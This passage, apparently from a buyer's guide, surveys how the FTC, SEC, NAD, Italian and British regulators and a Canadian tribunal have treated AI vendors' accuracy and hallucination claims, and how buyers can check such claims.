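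Under the proposal, hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology generally don't raise the same concerns, according to Inside Privacy's summary. A vendor that advertises a hallucination-free product would still need evidence, because the advertisement itself would be false if the product hallucinated.

Another part of the proposal could help buyers. The FTC says companies can reduce their risk by disclosing what their systems are designed to do, but only if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what customers expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough. By the same logic, a vendor that advertised "no hallucinations" on its home page would have a weak defence if it disclosed that "outputs may be inaccurate" only in clause 14 of its contract.

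Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government should not make itself the arbiter of truth and should return to protecting consumers. Their concern is reasonable, because deciding whether an answer is ideologically slanted is much harder than checking whether an accuracy figure came from a test.

The proposal's practical effect may be small. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, and that nearly all the examples in the FTC's statement are hypothetical. Public comments closed on 31 July. At the end of August, the official record of the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as proposed, with no effective date. Anyone who wants to rely on the statement should first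 check whether the FTC has adopted it.

### Claims to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has acted against companies that misled investors about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges. Delphia had said that it used AI and its clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that Delphia could not do this.

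The SEC's case against Presto Automation is relevant to buyers of enterprise software. Presto sold restaurant chains a voice system that took drive-through orders, and told investors that the system removed the need for staff to take them. The SEC found in January 2025 that people had to step in on the great majority of orders. Presto paid no fine. A restaurant that had bought the system to save labour would have wanted to know the share of orders that needed human help, which is the equivalent of a refusal rate.

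Buyers can also check marketing claims against a vendor's annual report, which is free to read. A company listed on an American stock exchange has to describe its main risks there, and its lawyers have good reason to be frank. If a vendor promises an end to hallucinations in its brochure but warns investors that its AI may produce false output, the buyer can send both passages to the salesperson and ask which one the contract will reflect.

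### The advertising industry's own referee

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, reviews advertising claims for the industry. Competitors bring many of its cases, and it starts others itself. The NAD asks the advertiser for evidence, then publishes its conclusions. Companies take part voluntarily, but if one refuses, the NAD can refer it to the FTC.

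In June 2025 the National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed Microsoft's advertising for Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. Microsoft had cited a study in which 67% of users said they were more productive after six weeks, 70% after ten weeks, and 75% after more than ten. The NAD concluded that the study showed only that people felt more productive, which was not good evidence that they were. It recommended that Microsoft drop or change its productivity claim. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would comply.

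The same problem could occur with a claim about hallucinations. If 90% of lawyers in a vendor's survey say they trust its citations, the vendor has measured trust rather than accuracy, because lawyers who rarely open the cited cases could give the same answer whether 2% or 20% of the citations were misgrounded.

The National Advertising Division (NAD) looks at the evidence behind a claim more closely than most regulators do, and usually decides within months. It cannot fine companies or order refunds, and buyers rarely bring cases.

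### Outside the United States

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also handles consumer protection, opened an investigation into the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could hallucinate, or produce false information. The authority closed the case around the turn of the year after DeepSeek promised clearer and more prominent warnings. It did not fine the company or decide whether it had broken the law.

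The Italian case was about a missing warning rather than a false promise. That approach covers vendors that never advertise an accuracy figure, but a warning does little to help enterprise buyers, who already know that AI can be wrong and need to know how often.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, Jake Moffatt could apply for the discount after travelling, which the airline's actual policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers.

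The sum was small, but the ruling matters to anyone buying a customer-service assistant because the tribunal held the airline responsible for the information on its website, whichever part supplied it. The home insurer could be liable in the same way if its assistant promised cover that a policy excludes. Whether the insurer could then recover the money from the vendor would depend on their contract.

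In the United Kingdom, the advertising industry's code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence before they publish objective claims, much like the American rule. The Advertising Standards Authority enforces the code, mostly by publishing its rulings and telling advertisers to withdraw the claims.

### What a buyer gets from enforcement

Enforcement comes late. Workado made its accuracy claims from November 2022 to June 2024, but the FTC's order against it became final in August 2025. A customer could have signed a one-year contract, relied on the tool and left before the FTC announced anything. Buyers therefore can't treat a clean record as a sign that a vendor's claims are true, especially when the product is new.

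Regulators also rarely test the product. The FTC took its Workado figures from the students who built the model. In a 2024 case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, it cited tests by NIST. Both were good sources, but the FTC could use them only because others had already done the testing. Few such tests exist for a legal assistant or an insurer's chatbot, so the FTC would have to ask the vendor for evidence and judge whether it was adequate. The FTC can catch a vendor with no evidence this way, but it may not notice that a respectable-looking test was too easy.

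The public record is the most dependable benefit of enforcement. Complaints and orders are free to read, and they describe a company's methods in more detail than its marketing does. A buyer should search the websites of the FTC, the SEC, the NAD and the attorney general in the vendor's home state, using the vendor's current and former names. A search for Workado alone might miss advertisements under the name Content at Scale, and the product that Pieces made has a new owner and a new name. Since most cases end without an admission, the buyer should read the complaint as an accusation and ask the vendor for its reply.

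Buyers can also apply the substantiation rule by asking a vendor what evidence it had on the day it first published a figure. A vendor that ran a proper test can send a dated report. One that needs a few weeks to put something together may have published the figure before it had evidence.

Buyers can help fill the gap in testing. The insurer should save dated copies of the advertisements it relied on, since the FTC's evidence against Workado included copies of Workado's website from October 2023 and April 2024. If the insurer's own test contradicts an advertised figure, it can send both to the FTC or a state attorney general, after checking that its contract's confidentiality clause allows this. Two hundred graded answers, with the documents that show which ones are wrong, would be more direct evidence of an error rate than anything Texas published about Pieces.
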